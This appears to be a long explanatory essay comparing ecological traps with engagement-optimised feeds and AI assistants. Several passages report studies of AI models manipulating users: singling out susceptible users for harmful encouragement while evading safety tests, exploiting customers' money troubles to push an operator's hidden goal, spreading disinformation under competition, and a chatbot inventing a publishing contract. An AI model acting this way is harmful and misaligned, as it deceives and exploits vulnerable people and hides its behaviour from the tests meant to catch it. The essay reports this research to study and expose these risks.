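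People also set evolutionary traps on purpose. In the Galápagos, conservationists cleared more than 230,000 feral goats from three islands. Hunting on the ground and from helicopters killed about 99 per cent of them. The last few were very hard to find, and earlier campaigns had failed at this stage, so the team fitted captured females with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" sought out the remaining goats, and hunters followed the signal. To draw out wary males, the team then sterilised the females and used hormones to keep them in heat.

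To protect maize from moths whose larvae bore into the stems, researchers worked out which plant scents attract the moths. They then looked for plants that gave off as many of these scents as possible but on which the larvae grew poorly. A "trap crop" of these plants around a field draws the moths away from the maize.

Engagement optimisation resembles the first half of this work, finding out which cues attract and supplying more of them. It has no equivalent of the second half, because the researchers wanted a plant that was bad for the larvae, whereas a company usually gains nothing from its users being worse off. Any harm to users comes from the company selecting for attraction while nothing maintains quality, as happened with the squares in Maslow's Gridworld.

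To stop animals from escaping, Robertson and colleagues advise managers to use several cues at once, vary them over time so that animals can't learn to avoid any one of them, and save the strongest lure for the last survivors. A feed that mixes news, jokes, friends and arguments similarly uses varied cues, although the company may only be trying to prevent boredom.

The aims also differ. Robertson and colleagues leave hunting and fishing out of their review because hunters and anglers usually want to keep harvesting a population, not wipe it out. Like a fishery, a company that profits from its users' attention has some reason to keep them well enough to return, but no reason to care about them beyond that.

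Their review also pooled the results of 27 papers on accidental traps and found that animals fared worst where people had only made a poor option more attractive, without making anything worse. They suggest that such traps are more likely to be severe. If the same were true of feeds, stronger cues would be a greater concern than declining content. But many of the animal cases involve death or complete breeding failure, so the comparison is loose.

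### Developers who talked about hooking people

Some people who build recommender systems talk about catching users, whereas roads trap mayflies by accident. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of music recommenders between 2011 and 2016 for *Captivating algorithms* (2018), and found that they often spoke of users as prey. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked," said the chief scientist of a personalised radio service, whom Seaver calls Mike. He explained that the software tailored its choices closely to established listeners but had no information about new ones, so it played them hits.

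In the 1990s, before developers saw their work this way, they built recommenders to help people find things in large catalogues, and judged the systems by how accurately they predicted users' ratings. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had cut the error in Netflix's predictions by 10 per cent, but it never used the winning system. The company was moving from posting DVDs to streaming films, and it now wanted to keep subscribers watching. Researchers were also finding that, beyond a certain point, better predictions did not make people more satisfied.

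Streaming gave companies detailed records of what people played, skipped and repeated. Developers began to treat continued use as evidence of satisfaction, and to measure success by the number of active users and the length of their visits. According to Seaver, this eased a conflict between developers, who often wanted to help users, and business staff, who wanted to capture them, because both could now work towards the same measures. Mike spoke, without apparent irony, of both serving listeners and getting them addicted.

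Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that wants to please its users and assumes that longer visits mean happier ones. Seaver's fieldwork with developers of music services shows that this company has real counterparts, although Seaver studied only part of one industry and some of the talk about addiction may have been bravado. The fieldwork is good evidence of what these developers were aiming for, but it did not test whether their listeners would have been better off with less music.

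### When the software changes what people want

Models of habitat choice usually hold preferences fixed, so "the worse habitat" means the same thing throughout, but a feed can change its users' preferences. On X, people who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and some may have come to like posts they would not have chosen before.

Software can have an incentive to change users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably and so were easier to engage. One recommender maximised engagement at the next choice only, and another did so over a long series of choices.

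The far-sighted recommender pushed most users towards the same narrow set of tastes. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But when the researchers valued the same items by users' original tastes, the far-sighted recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Someone choosing between them on engagement alone would therefore have picked the one that served users' original tastes worse.

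The researchers then rewarded the far-sighted recommender for also satisfying the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The remedy is crude because it would also discourage welcome changes in taste, such as coming to like jazz. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement, and they have not shown how often it does so on real platforms.

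Even if we know a person's preferences perfectly, it can be unclear which of them should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob. In each round, the software either shows Bob conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. At first, he would score being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table adds up the scores over three rounds.

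| What the software does | Scored by how Bob feels each time | Scored by the original Bob | Scored by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

Software that maximises the total of how Bob feels in each round will convert him if there are three rounds, because two rounds of enthusiasm outweigh one of disgust. With only two rounds it would leave him alone, since his feelings would total 0 if he were converted and 20 if he weren't. Bob before conversion thinks the treatment he would later prefer is terrible, and Bob after conversion thinks the same of the treatment he used to prefer. Whether he has fallen into a trap therefore depends on whether we judge by his old preferences or his new ones.

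Carroll and colleagues apply the same numbers to Diana, who is slumped on the couch scrolling through bad news and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana, even if they sided with the original Bob. The scores are identical in both cases, so they don't capture what makes Bob's change bad and Diana's good.

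Carroll and colleagues compare eight general rules for serving people whose preferences change, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or rules out too much. If software always follows a person's initial preferences, someone who starts out as a conspiracy theorist will stay one. If it optimises for their final preferences, it is rewarded for manipulating them into being satisfied. If it acts only when every version of the person would prefer that to being left alone, it can never nudge Diana.

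A different approach is to ask how the change came about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adapts a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People "opt" for a new life when they face the decision as their own, "convert" when pressure overrides their judgement, and "drift" when they get there through inertia. The distinction doesn't measure welfare, since someone can drift into a life they enjoy or opt for one that makes them miserable.

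Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. The guard knew something had gone wrong once he found out that the contract was invented. Preferences usually drift without any such discovery, so a person who gradually loses interest in old hobbies over a year of watching short videos may never notice the change.

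Researchers can be most confident that an app has left someone worse off when the person's earlier and current preferences both support that conclusion. For example, someone may have wanted eight hours' sleep before they began using an app and still want it now, but get six because of the app. When the two sets of preferences lead to different conclusions, researchers should report both. To do this, they need a record of what people wanted before they started using the app, and studies of long-standing users usually begin too late to collect one.

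### Singling out susceptible users

An AI system can respond differently to each person, whereas every mayfly meets the same road. Language models can learn to use this ability to exploit the people who are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

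Nobody instructed the model to do this. A model scored highest by treating the two groups differently, because encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98 per cent. The harm was also hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they were unlikely to contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, which reduced the harm only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in another it replaced an obvious lie with subtler steering. The users were simulated, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in real products.

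Companies can also cause such targeting by giving an assistant instructions that the customer never sees. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline passenger who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without instructions to promote either option, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the passenger's shortage of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

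Fourteen of the models pushed the option the company wanted, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, customers who said money was extremely tight met this kind of pressure more often than those who said money was no issue. The difference was 10.4 percentage points after allowing for how the models behaved without a goal. For anxious customers it was 6.7 points. But customers who said they had nobody to talk to got no worse treatment, and those who said they didn't understand the subject got slightly better treatment than those who did.

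The customers were also artificial, so no real person accepted a bad voucher. But Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants, by Sabour and colleagues, in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. The participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This is close to a severe trap, with the adviser's apparent helpfulness as the misleading cue.

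Susceptible people may not be a fixed group. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's responses to manipulative messages varied with the wording and the situation, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which were still visible a week later. Someone might dismiss a piece of advice in the morning but follow it that night after a bad phone call, and an assistant that remembers its conversations may have a record of both moods.

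### Does the risk of losing users restrain a company?

A company that harms its users may lose them. Suppose it earns $10 a month from each user and loses 5 per cent of its users every month. The average user then stays for 20 months and brings in $200. A change that raises monthly income per user to $11 pays only if the company loses less than 5.5 per cent of its users each month. If it loses 6 per cent, the average user brings in $183, and the change costs the company money.

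Parasites face a similar trade-off, because they spread less if they kill their hosts too soon. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on. But these strains still killed most infected rabbits, so a parasite can do great harm even when its dependence on the host limits that harm.

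The argument from retention works best when users notice a harm, blame the product for it and can easily leave, as with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues model clickbait as content that increases engagement today but makes people distrust the recommendations afterwards. In their model, software that looks only one step ahead always shows clickbait, but looking further ahead leads it to avoid clickbait. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. User complaints also led OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

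Looking further ahead has the opposite effect in Bob's case. Converting him is not worthwhile over two rounds but is over three, and it becomes more worthwhile the longer he stays. A company that plans for the long run therefore has good reason to avoid harms that users come to resent, but it may also have good reason to change users in ways they come to like.

Retention also fails to protect people from harms they don't notice. Few people will leave Facebook over a slight change in mood. Habit and attachment can keep people coming back while they enjoy a product less, and the company will then count their continued use as loyalty. If the harm affects only a few people, the company would hardly notice if they left. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the users the model exploited were also the ones who rewarded it for doing so.

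Unlike a service that sells advertising, one that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when someone watches for another hour. But a subscription company still needs people to renew, and it may take heavy use as a sign that they will. Seaver dates the change at Netflix to the period when it began streaming to subscribers, and its engineers measured enjoyment partly by how long people watched.

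Competition can help, because users who have a better alternative sooner leave a feed that is hard to stop using. This works only if the alternative is better for users and they can tell that it is. But if companies compete on the cues that people notice first, competition strengthens those cues.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more promotion of harmful behaviour. In a sales task, a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. These problems appeared even when the models were instructed to be truthful. The models stood in for people posting or selling things rather than for platforms, but platforms also have to win over audiences who can't check everything before they choose.

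### Who is responsible?

The road would work just as well if every mayfly flew to the creek instead. The road builders did not want the insects there and gained nothing from their mistake. They may still deserve some blame for negligence if they know about the dead eggs and could prevent them cheaply.

The philosopher Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), called it opportunistic to harm people in a way that makes use of them, and thought this harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. A company makes use of people's weakness when it earns money from the minutes they spend scrolling after they wanted to stop. The sleep they lose is a side effect, since the company would earn just as much if they made up the sleep the next morning.

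A user's decision to tap the screen can't by itself excuse the designer, though designers often reply that their users choose freely. BJ Fogg, who founded a laboratory at Stanford to study persuasive technology, defines persuasion as an attempt to change people without coercion. Seaver compares this with a 1900 definition by Otis Mason, a museum curator, who described an animal trap as an invention for inducing animals to commit "incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". In one of Mason's examples, a bear crawls between two logs and pulls the trigger itself, and its part in its own capture doesn't excuse the trapper either.

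Unlike a bear in an ecological trap, a person can agree to be captivated. Readers buy thrillers hoping they won't be able to put them down, and we don't usually accuse the novelist of trapping them. The difference is partly whether people would still accept the method if they understood it. Thriller readers would, but passengers would not accept an airline's assistant using their poverty to sell them a worse deal, which is why the instruction to do so has to stay hidden.

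Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. One company trains the model, another writes its instructions, and the customer sees only the reply. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell from the conversation alone if a push towards one option came from the instructions or from the model itself. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, their detector scored 53 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100. Training it on more styles of instruction raised the score to 84. Regulators would find this much easier if they could demand to see the instructions.

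The model's developer shares the responsibility, because it can influence how the model responds to such instructions. One of the 15 models, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies, whatever the instructions, so developers of the other models can't easily argue that exploitation was unavoidable.

A team can set out to increase session length, run hundreds of tests and end up with a product that harms people, without anyone on the team having ordered the harm, chosen it or known about it. Malice is therefore unlikely, but the result is not an accident in the way the asphalt was. The team chose what to measure, kept the versions that scored best and could have asked the people in each test whether they were glad of the extra time.

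## What happens when a whole population uses the same system?

A trap can kill nearly every animal that enters it and still have little effect on the species if few animals come across it. Ecologists model many habitats at once, including how animals move between them, to find out when traps endanger a whole population.

### When traps endanger a population

In *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) simulated landscapes of up to 50 habitat patches that differed in size, quality and position. They turned some patches into traps by making them up to ten times as attractive and lowering survival or breeding there, and compared each landscape with the same one without traps. Across 2,688 simulations, traps nearly always hurt the population, and the median fall in its growth rate was 45 per cent.

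The damage was greatest when traps were common, very attractive and very harmful, a combination that Hale and colleagues call "triple jeopardy". An earlier model of migratory songbirds had suggested that populations die out once traps make up more than 30 per cent of the habitat. The new simulations showed no such threshold, and the damage grew as traps became more common. Animals that travelled far suffered more, perhaps because they came across more traps. In a few simulations a trap helped the population, mainly when it did little harm and stood in the middle of the landscape, where it drew animals in and connected them to good patches beyond it.

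How the trap arose also matters. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds choosing between two habitats, one where the population would grow by about 7 per cent a year and one where it would grow by 2 per cent. After 20 years, they either ruined good habitat that the birds went on preferring, or turned useless land into an equally bad habitat that looked attractive. Over the next 100 years, the population died out more often in the first case. In the second, some of the best habitat remained and some birds still used it. The difference shrank, but remained, when both landscapes had the same average quality.

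Crowding can protect a trapped population, but this protection is lost when numbers are low, which is when the population most needs it. Suppose a landscape has 300 territories in a trap, where numbers fall by 10 per cent a year, and 700 in good habitat, where they rise by 7 per cent. Every bird prefers the trap, but each territory holds only one. If there are 900 birds, 300 take the trap and the other 600 take the good habitat, so the population grows to 912 after a year. If there are only 300 birds, they all fit in the trap and the population falls to 270.

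### What carries over to users

The three conditions for a dangerous trap apply to people too. The total harm a feed does depends on how many people can reach it, how strongly it attracts them and how much worse off it leaves each one. If we are willing to add welfare across people, a loss of one point for each of 100 million users equals a loss of 100 points for each of a million, so a harm too small for anyone to notice in their own life can still matter.

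The distinction between new and ruined habitat also applies to apps. When a new app appears, people can still spend the evening as they did before. We might expect more damage from an update that worsens an app they already rely on, because it takes away something good while keeping its familiar appearance.

Population size gives less warning of a trap among users than among birds. Birds in a bad enough trap become scarce, and somebody counting them will eventually notice. Users rarely die of their choice. Someone whose feed has made life slightly worse still opens it the next day and is counted in the company's figures, so the number of users can rise while their welfare falls. A trap habitat can also fill up, which pushes some birds into better habitat, but a feed can take another million people, so nobody has to move to a better alternative.

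The alternative can also get worse as people leave it. An evening without social media may be less enjoyable once all of a person's friends use it to arrange their evenings. In the bird simulations, by contrast, good habitat stays good when other birds desert it.

Population-wide harm is hard to detect because trials in which one person quits alone cannot capture it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that widespread social media use could affect even teenagers who have never had an account. Their friends may show them posts, pass on their own low mood or leave them out of plans, and schools and other institutions may come to assume that everyone is online.

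Suppose that mass adoption lowers every teenager's well-being by five points, and that users lose one more. A trial in which individual users quit would show a harm of one point, although users have lost six. Such a trial could also make the system look worse than it is, if abstainers benefit from having better-informed friends. Felton does not estimate either effect, and argues only that small results from individual trials are weak evidence against a large effect on society. A trial that randomised whole groups, such as schools, would come closer to measuring that effect. The comparison of American colleges before and after Facebook arrived also captures effects on whole groups, because everyone at a college was exposed at about the same time.

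### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Economists have measured how much the choices of other people matter. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok, Instagram or their maps apps. Students who used the app answered three questions:

- How much would you need to leave while everyone else stays?
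- How much would you need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at your university to leave, for payment?
- Would you rather that all participating students, including you, left or stayed, and how much is that worth to you?

The researchers told students that a computer would draw the actual offer at random and that their answers would decide whether they accepted it. Exaggerating their price could therefore only lose them a deal they wanted.

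| Average value of four weeks' use | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| If only you leave | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| If others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| If everyone leaves, compared with everyone staying | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

The first row shows the usual measure of a free app's value, and by that measure both social platforms are worth a good deal to their users. The negative numbers in the third row mean that the same users would on average pay for everyone to be off the platform, themselves included. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay something for this. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay more, an average of $65, to have the others leave.

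The first and third rows differ because they compare using the app with different things. The first compares it with being the only one who has left, and Bursztyn and colleagues call the result individual surplus. The third compares it with the app not existing, which gives the product market surplus. The gap between them is non-user utility, or how well off someone is without the app while others use it. If we set life without the app for anyone at zero, then

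$$\text{individual surplus} = \text{product market surplus} - \text{non-user utility}$$

For TikTok, this gives

$$55 = -24 - (-79)$$

So compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off as the only one to leave, which makes staying better by $55. Being the only one without Instagram would leave the average user $53 worse off.

In what Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap, a person finds it best to use a product while others do, but would prefer that it did not exist. This is a problem for revealed preference even when everyone chooses without error, because a person's choice shows only that they prefer using the product to being left out.

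### Would an agreement to leave hold?

It might seem that the students only need to agree to leave together. The second row of the table suggests that this would not be enough. Even if most others had left, the average TikTok user would still want $39 to stay off. Putting the three answers together gives the average user's position in each situation:

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
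| You use it | −$24 | $39 |
| You don't | −$79 | $0 |

Using TikTok is better for you whatever others do, by $55 if they stay and $39 if they leave. Yet everyone does worse when all use it than when none do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. People who agreed to leave would each be tempted to go back, so the agreement would need enforcement.

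The students seem to like TikTok best when few of their peers are on it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy having access to trends that others lack, or may use the platform more for information than for socialising. The table simplifies by using averages and by assuming that everyone asked to leave did so. The rest of the world would also still be on TikTok.

A company can gain from such a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product, without improving the product itself. If the cost of being the only one to leave TikTok rose from $79 to $100, the average user would have to be paid $76 to leave instead of $55. By the usual measure TikTok would look more valuable, though its users would have gained nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue, making it obvious who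 doesn't own an iPhone.

Pressure among existing users can have a similar effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes an economic model in which people compete for likes and followers, and more intense competition tends to enlarge the network while harming its members. Instagram tested hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021, saying it wanted to make the platform less competitive, but then made hiding them optional instead of the default.

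### How far to trust the numbers

The study included maps apps as a check. If students simply disliked technology companies, or enjoyed switching things off for everyone, they would have wanted to be rid of maps as well, but on average they did not. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without maps apps, compared with 58 per cent for Instagram.

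However, the value of maps still fell by $32 between the first row and the third. Any nuisance from being the only one without a map seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some of it could come from dislike of large technology companies or of other people's phone habits. If all of it did, and the same feelings lowered the figures for social media by as much, we would have to add $32 back to those figures, making Instagram's existence worth $26 to the average user and TikTok's $8. Many individual users would still be in a product market trap, but the average user would not. So the maps comparison supports the claim that being left out matters more for Instagram than for maps, but weakens the claim that Instagram makes its average user worse off. Even without this adjustment, the median Instagram user in the study put a small positive value, about $10, on keeping it.

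The sample is also a problem. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached were willing to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. The researchers asked the Instagram users who refused whether they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 39 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is lower but still a large share of users. Nearly three quarters of the users in the final sample were women and their average age was 21, so we can infer little about older adults or children from the dollar amounts.

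It is also unclear how many TikTok users are trapped. Although 60 per cent would pay for everyone to take a four-week break, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. The mass deactivation never took place, because the researchers had to recruit two thirds of the students at a university and did not manage this at any. But students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of it going ahead at about 45 per cent, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

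### A correct choice with a bad result

If these students judge their situation correctly, they are not in an ecological trap, because no better option is within their reach. A mayfly could fly to the creek whatever the other mayflies did, but a student can't choose a campus without TikTok. Each student can only use it or be left out, and by their own valuations using it is better. This is a coordination failure rather than the result of a misleading cue or a lack of willpower, so a feed could leave a whole population worse off even if nobody chooses badly.

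If one person leaves while others stay, the ecological trap explanation predicts that they will be better off, perhaps to their surprise, whereas the product market trap explanation predicts that they will be worse off and would gain only if others left too.

By this test the evidence is mixed. The adults who left Facebook in the deactivation experiments felt slightly better, though nearly everyone they knew was still free to use it. That would be unlikely if leaving on one's own carried a large penalty. But those experiments measured mood, whereas the students gave a price, and TikTok may be harder for 21-year-olds to leave than Facebook was for their parents' generation.

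The students may also overestimate what they would miss, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. They asked the Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform how they would feel if they were the only one to leave. Missing out was mentioned by 38 per cent, but 35 per cent said leaving would make little difference and 18 per cent thought it would do them good. If the last group are right, they would benefit from leaving even if nobody else did, so their problem is closer to an ordinary trap or to weak self-control.

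Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as a reason for using it, and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. On TikTok the figures were 40 and 33 per cent. Instagram use therefore looks more like a coordination failure, and TikTok use like a mixture of coordination failure and poor self-control. To separate these causes, researchers could ask users what they expect from quitting on their own, have some quit alone and others quit with their friends, and compare the results with the forecasts.

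When everyone leaves a platform together, the value users place on the alternatives changes too. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises an experiment that compared a ban on TikTok for everyone with one person's deactivation. The share of users who valued Instagram more under the ban was 25 percentage points larger than the share who valued it less. The difference was 15.5 points for Snapchat, which people who left TikTok on their own did not see as a replacement. An experiment in which people leave one at a time can therefore make the alternatives look worse than they would be if everyone moved.

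### Do animals get caught this way?

The most familiar way animals affect each other's choice of habitat is crowding. When a bird takes a territory in a trap, there is one fewer for the next, so latecomers are pushed towards the better habitat. TikTok has the opposite effect on students, because each one who joins makes it harder for the next to stay away.

Attraction to one's own kind is a closer parallel. The young reef fish that settle on dead coral because adults live there are joining others in a poor habitat, but the adults serve only as a cue. If a young fish would grow better on living coral whether or not others joined it, then it has made a mistake that it could correct alone.

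A true counterpart would be an animal that does worse if it moves alone. Seabirds that rely on a dense colony to drive off predators would fit if their island lost its fish while a better one lay empty nearby. A pair that moved by itself might lose its chicks to gulls, so each pair does best to stay, though all would do better on the other island. The colony is not in an ecological trap by Robertson and Hutto's criteria, because the other island is no better for a pair that moves alone. The birds are in the same position as the students, except that they might well stay on the new island once they had all moved, whereas the average student would want to go back to TikTok.

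A preference can also spread through upbringing, since many animals, like the mites raised on cucumber, favour the habitat they grew up in. In the simulations by Hale and colleagues, this usually weakened traps, because good habitats produce more young, which then seek out good habitats. People also tend to like what they grew up with, but this does not protect them in the same way, because a feed that makes its users slightly unhappy does not reduce the number of young people who copy them.

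### Is there pressure to use AI assistants?

People often use AI assistants alone, and they don't miss social events by not using one. Flattery or attachment might trap an AI companion's user, but fear of being left out probably wouldn't.

Schoolwork is different because students compete. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their child. Parents gave an amount for each of four scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount was more than 60 per cent higher in the 80 per cent scenario than in the 20 per cent scenario.

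Some parents also read that students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20 per cent worse in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. This changed their beliefs about AI's effect on skills, yet they would pay about as much as before. But the share who would prefer that no student used AI rose from 44 to 57 per cent. One parent explained the contradiction by saying, "I don't want them to fall behind their peers."

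The team's follow-up experiments favour pressure over imitation, in which parents take other families' use as a sign that AI is good. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI made no detectable difference to how good they thought it was or to their support for a ban.

But the parents were choosing for their children, and nobody measured how the teenagers fared. Each parent also saw all four scenarios, which may have prompted them to name a higher price for each one. The results are strongest as evidence about assistants that help people compete in school or at work. For companions, the pressure would have to be indirect. For example, if enough people took their troubles to an assistant, they might become less used to listening to each other's troubles, and a friend's advice could become harder to get. No experiment appears to have tested this.

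Widespread use could also make the assistants worse. If language models learn from more text produced by earlier models, they can become less accurate and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines the consequences when people work in pairs and share the benefit.

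In one of their cases, work done without AI is worth 2.25 to each of two partners and takes 2 units of effort. If both partners work this way, each gains 4.5 and is left with 2.5 after subtracting the effort. Using AI takes only 1.5 units and is just as good at first, so people switch. As they do, its output gets worse. The switching stops when half the population uses AI and its output is worth 1.75 to each partner. Both methods then leave people equally well off, with 2.25 each, which is less than before AI arrived. Each person gains by switching but passes part of the loss on to their partners.

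Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls when people would have done the task anyway and collapse is strong enough that some of them still do it by hand. For tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing meetings, AI makes people better off. The result depends on quality falling as use rises. Assistants have so far improved while their use has grown enormously, so either collapse has been weak or other advances have outweighed it. If collapse did set in, the population would end up worse off even if users choosing between an assistant and their own effort judged both correctly.

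## Do the remedies used for animals work for users?

Male giant jewel beetles in Australia recognise females by their size, colour and bumpy texture. Some brown beer bottles had bumps around the base that made them resemble large females, so males mobbed discarded bottles and ignored real females nearby. The trap disappeared when the manufacturer removed the bumps from the design. Robertson and Blumstein's *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* describes several ways to free animals, most of which, like the bottle redesign, don't require the animals to learn anything.

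### How ecologists disarm traps

One approach is to weaken the misleading cue. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels because the panels polarise light. Adding a white grid that doesn't polarise light removed almost all of the attraction for three families of insects. Florida does the same with the lights that lure turtle hatchlings inland. More than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted the state's recommendations, such as shading lamps and fitting bulbs with longer wavelengths that turtles can't see. Counts of green turtle nests have risen a hundredfold, although other conservation work contributed. Some local rules have loopholes, and some property owners are hard to persuade. Companies that sell their users' attention have a stronger reason to resist such changes than beachfront hotels, which don't profit from attracting hatchlings and so lose little by dimming their lights.

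Managers can instead improve the habitat that animals prefer. Young African penguins head for cold, plankton-rich water, which held plenty of sardines and anchovies until fishing fleets took most of them. Experimental closures of some fishing grounds improved the survival of chicks and raised the population's growth rate by up to 1 per cent a year, a small gain for a population that has been shrinking by 5.6 per cent a year. This evidence is also indirect, because the trap affects birds that are older than these chicks and have left the colony.

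Providing a better alternative can also help. Street lights on bridges draw mayflies away from the river, and the insects then lay their eggs on the asphalt. Lamps at the foot of the bridge keep them near the water, where they lay successfully.

If none of this is practical, managers can keep animals away from the trap. Endangered bark beetles lay eggs in logs at felling sites, and the young die at the sawmill. Moving the logs to central stores, away from the beetles, could raise breeding success by 5 to 23 per cent. Robertson and Blumstein also suggest covering carp ponds with nets to keep grebes out. Farmers change the fish from year to year, so someone would have to work out each spring which ponds to cover.

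Robertson and Blumstein give no case in which managers changed the animals' behaviour, and they say escape from a trap through learning or evolution is poorly documented. One exception involves quolls, small marsupial predators that die from eating poisonous cane toads in northern Australia. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine report in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (2010) that they fed captive quolls a small dead toad laced with a chemical that made them sick, and that these quolls survived longer after release than untrained ones.

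A well-meant remedy can also create a trap. Strecker's *Ecological traps in urban aquatic ecosystems* describes a restored wetland in western Oregon where conservationists planted the only plant that great copper caterpillars eat. The rare butterflies laid their eggs there, but the wetland flooded every year and few caterpillars survived. Invasive grasses hid the plant in wetlands that did not flood, so the butterflies found it most easily where their caterpillars were most likely to die. The conservationists had supplied the plant that attracted the butterflies without the conditions that used to come with it. A company could make a similar mistake by advertising an AI companion as good for lonely people before finding out whether it is.

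### Matching the remedy to the cause

People may keep using a product that is bad for them because a cue misleads them, because their self-control is weak, because the software adapts to whatever holds their attention, or because everyone they know uses it. Most remedies deal with only one of these causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Why it fails against the others |
|---|---|---|
| Removing autoplay or endless scroll | Weak control | The posts mislead as before, the company can test a new hook, and friends are still on the app |
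| Ranking by stated preference | Adaptive design, by changing what the software learns from | Users can be wrong about what is good for them, scroll too long through posts they like, or stay for fear of missing out |
| Training assistants against sycophancy | Misleading cue | An honest assistant can still be hard to put down, later training can bring flattery back, and pressure to use it remains |
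| Pauses and time limits | Weak control | Users who see no problem dismiss them, software can adapt to shorter visits, and limits leave the user's friends on the app |
| Age limits | Coordination among children | Those who get round the limit meet the same cues, the same temptations and the same adaptive feed |
| Media education | Misleading cue | Knowledge doesn't supply self-control, goes out of date as software changes, and doesn't move anyone's friends |
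| Fees and group pledges | Coordination | People whom a cue has misled will pay or refuse to sign, and those with weak control may lapse |

### Interrupting the scroll

Autoplay and endless scroll remove the moments when someone might stop. In Kleinberg's model, restoring those moments would lower moreishness. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the worked example, a user would take one unwanted item per visit instead of four, and utility would rise from 1 to 4. But the average session would shrink by about a fifth, from 14 items to 11, and a company that judges its feed by session length would count that as a loss.

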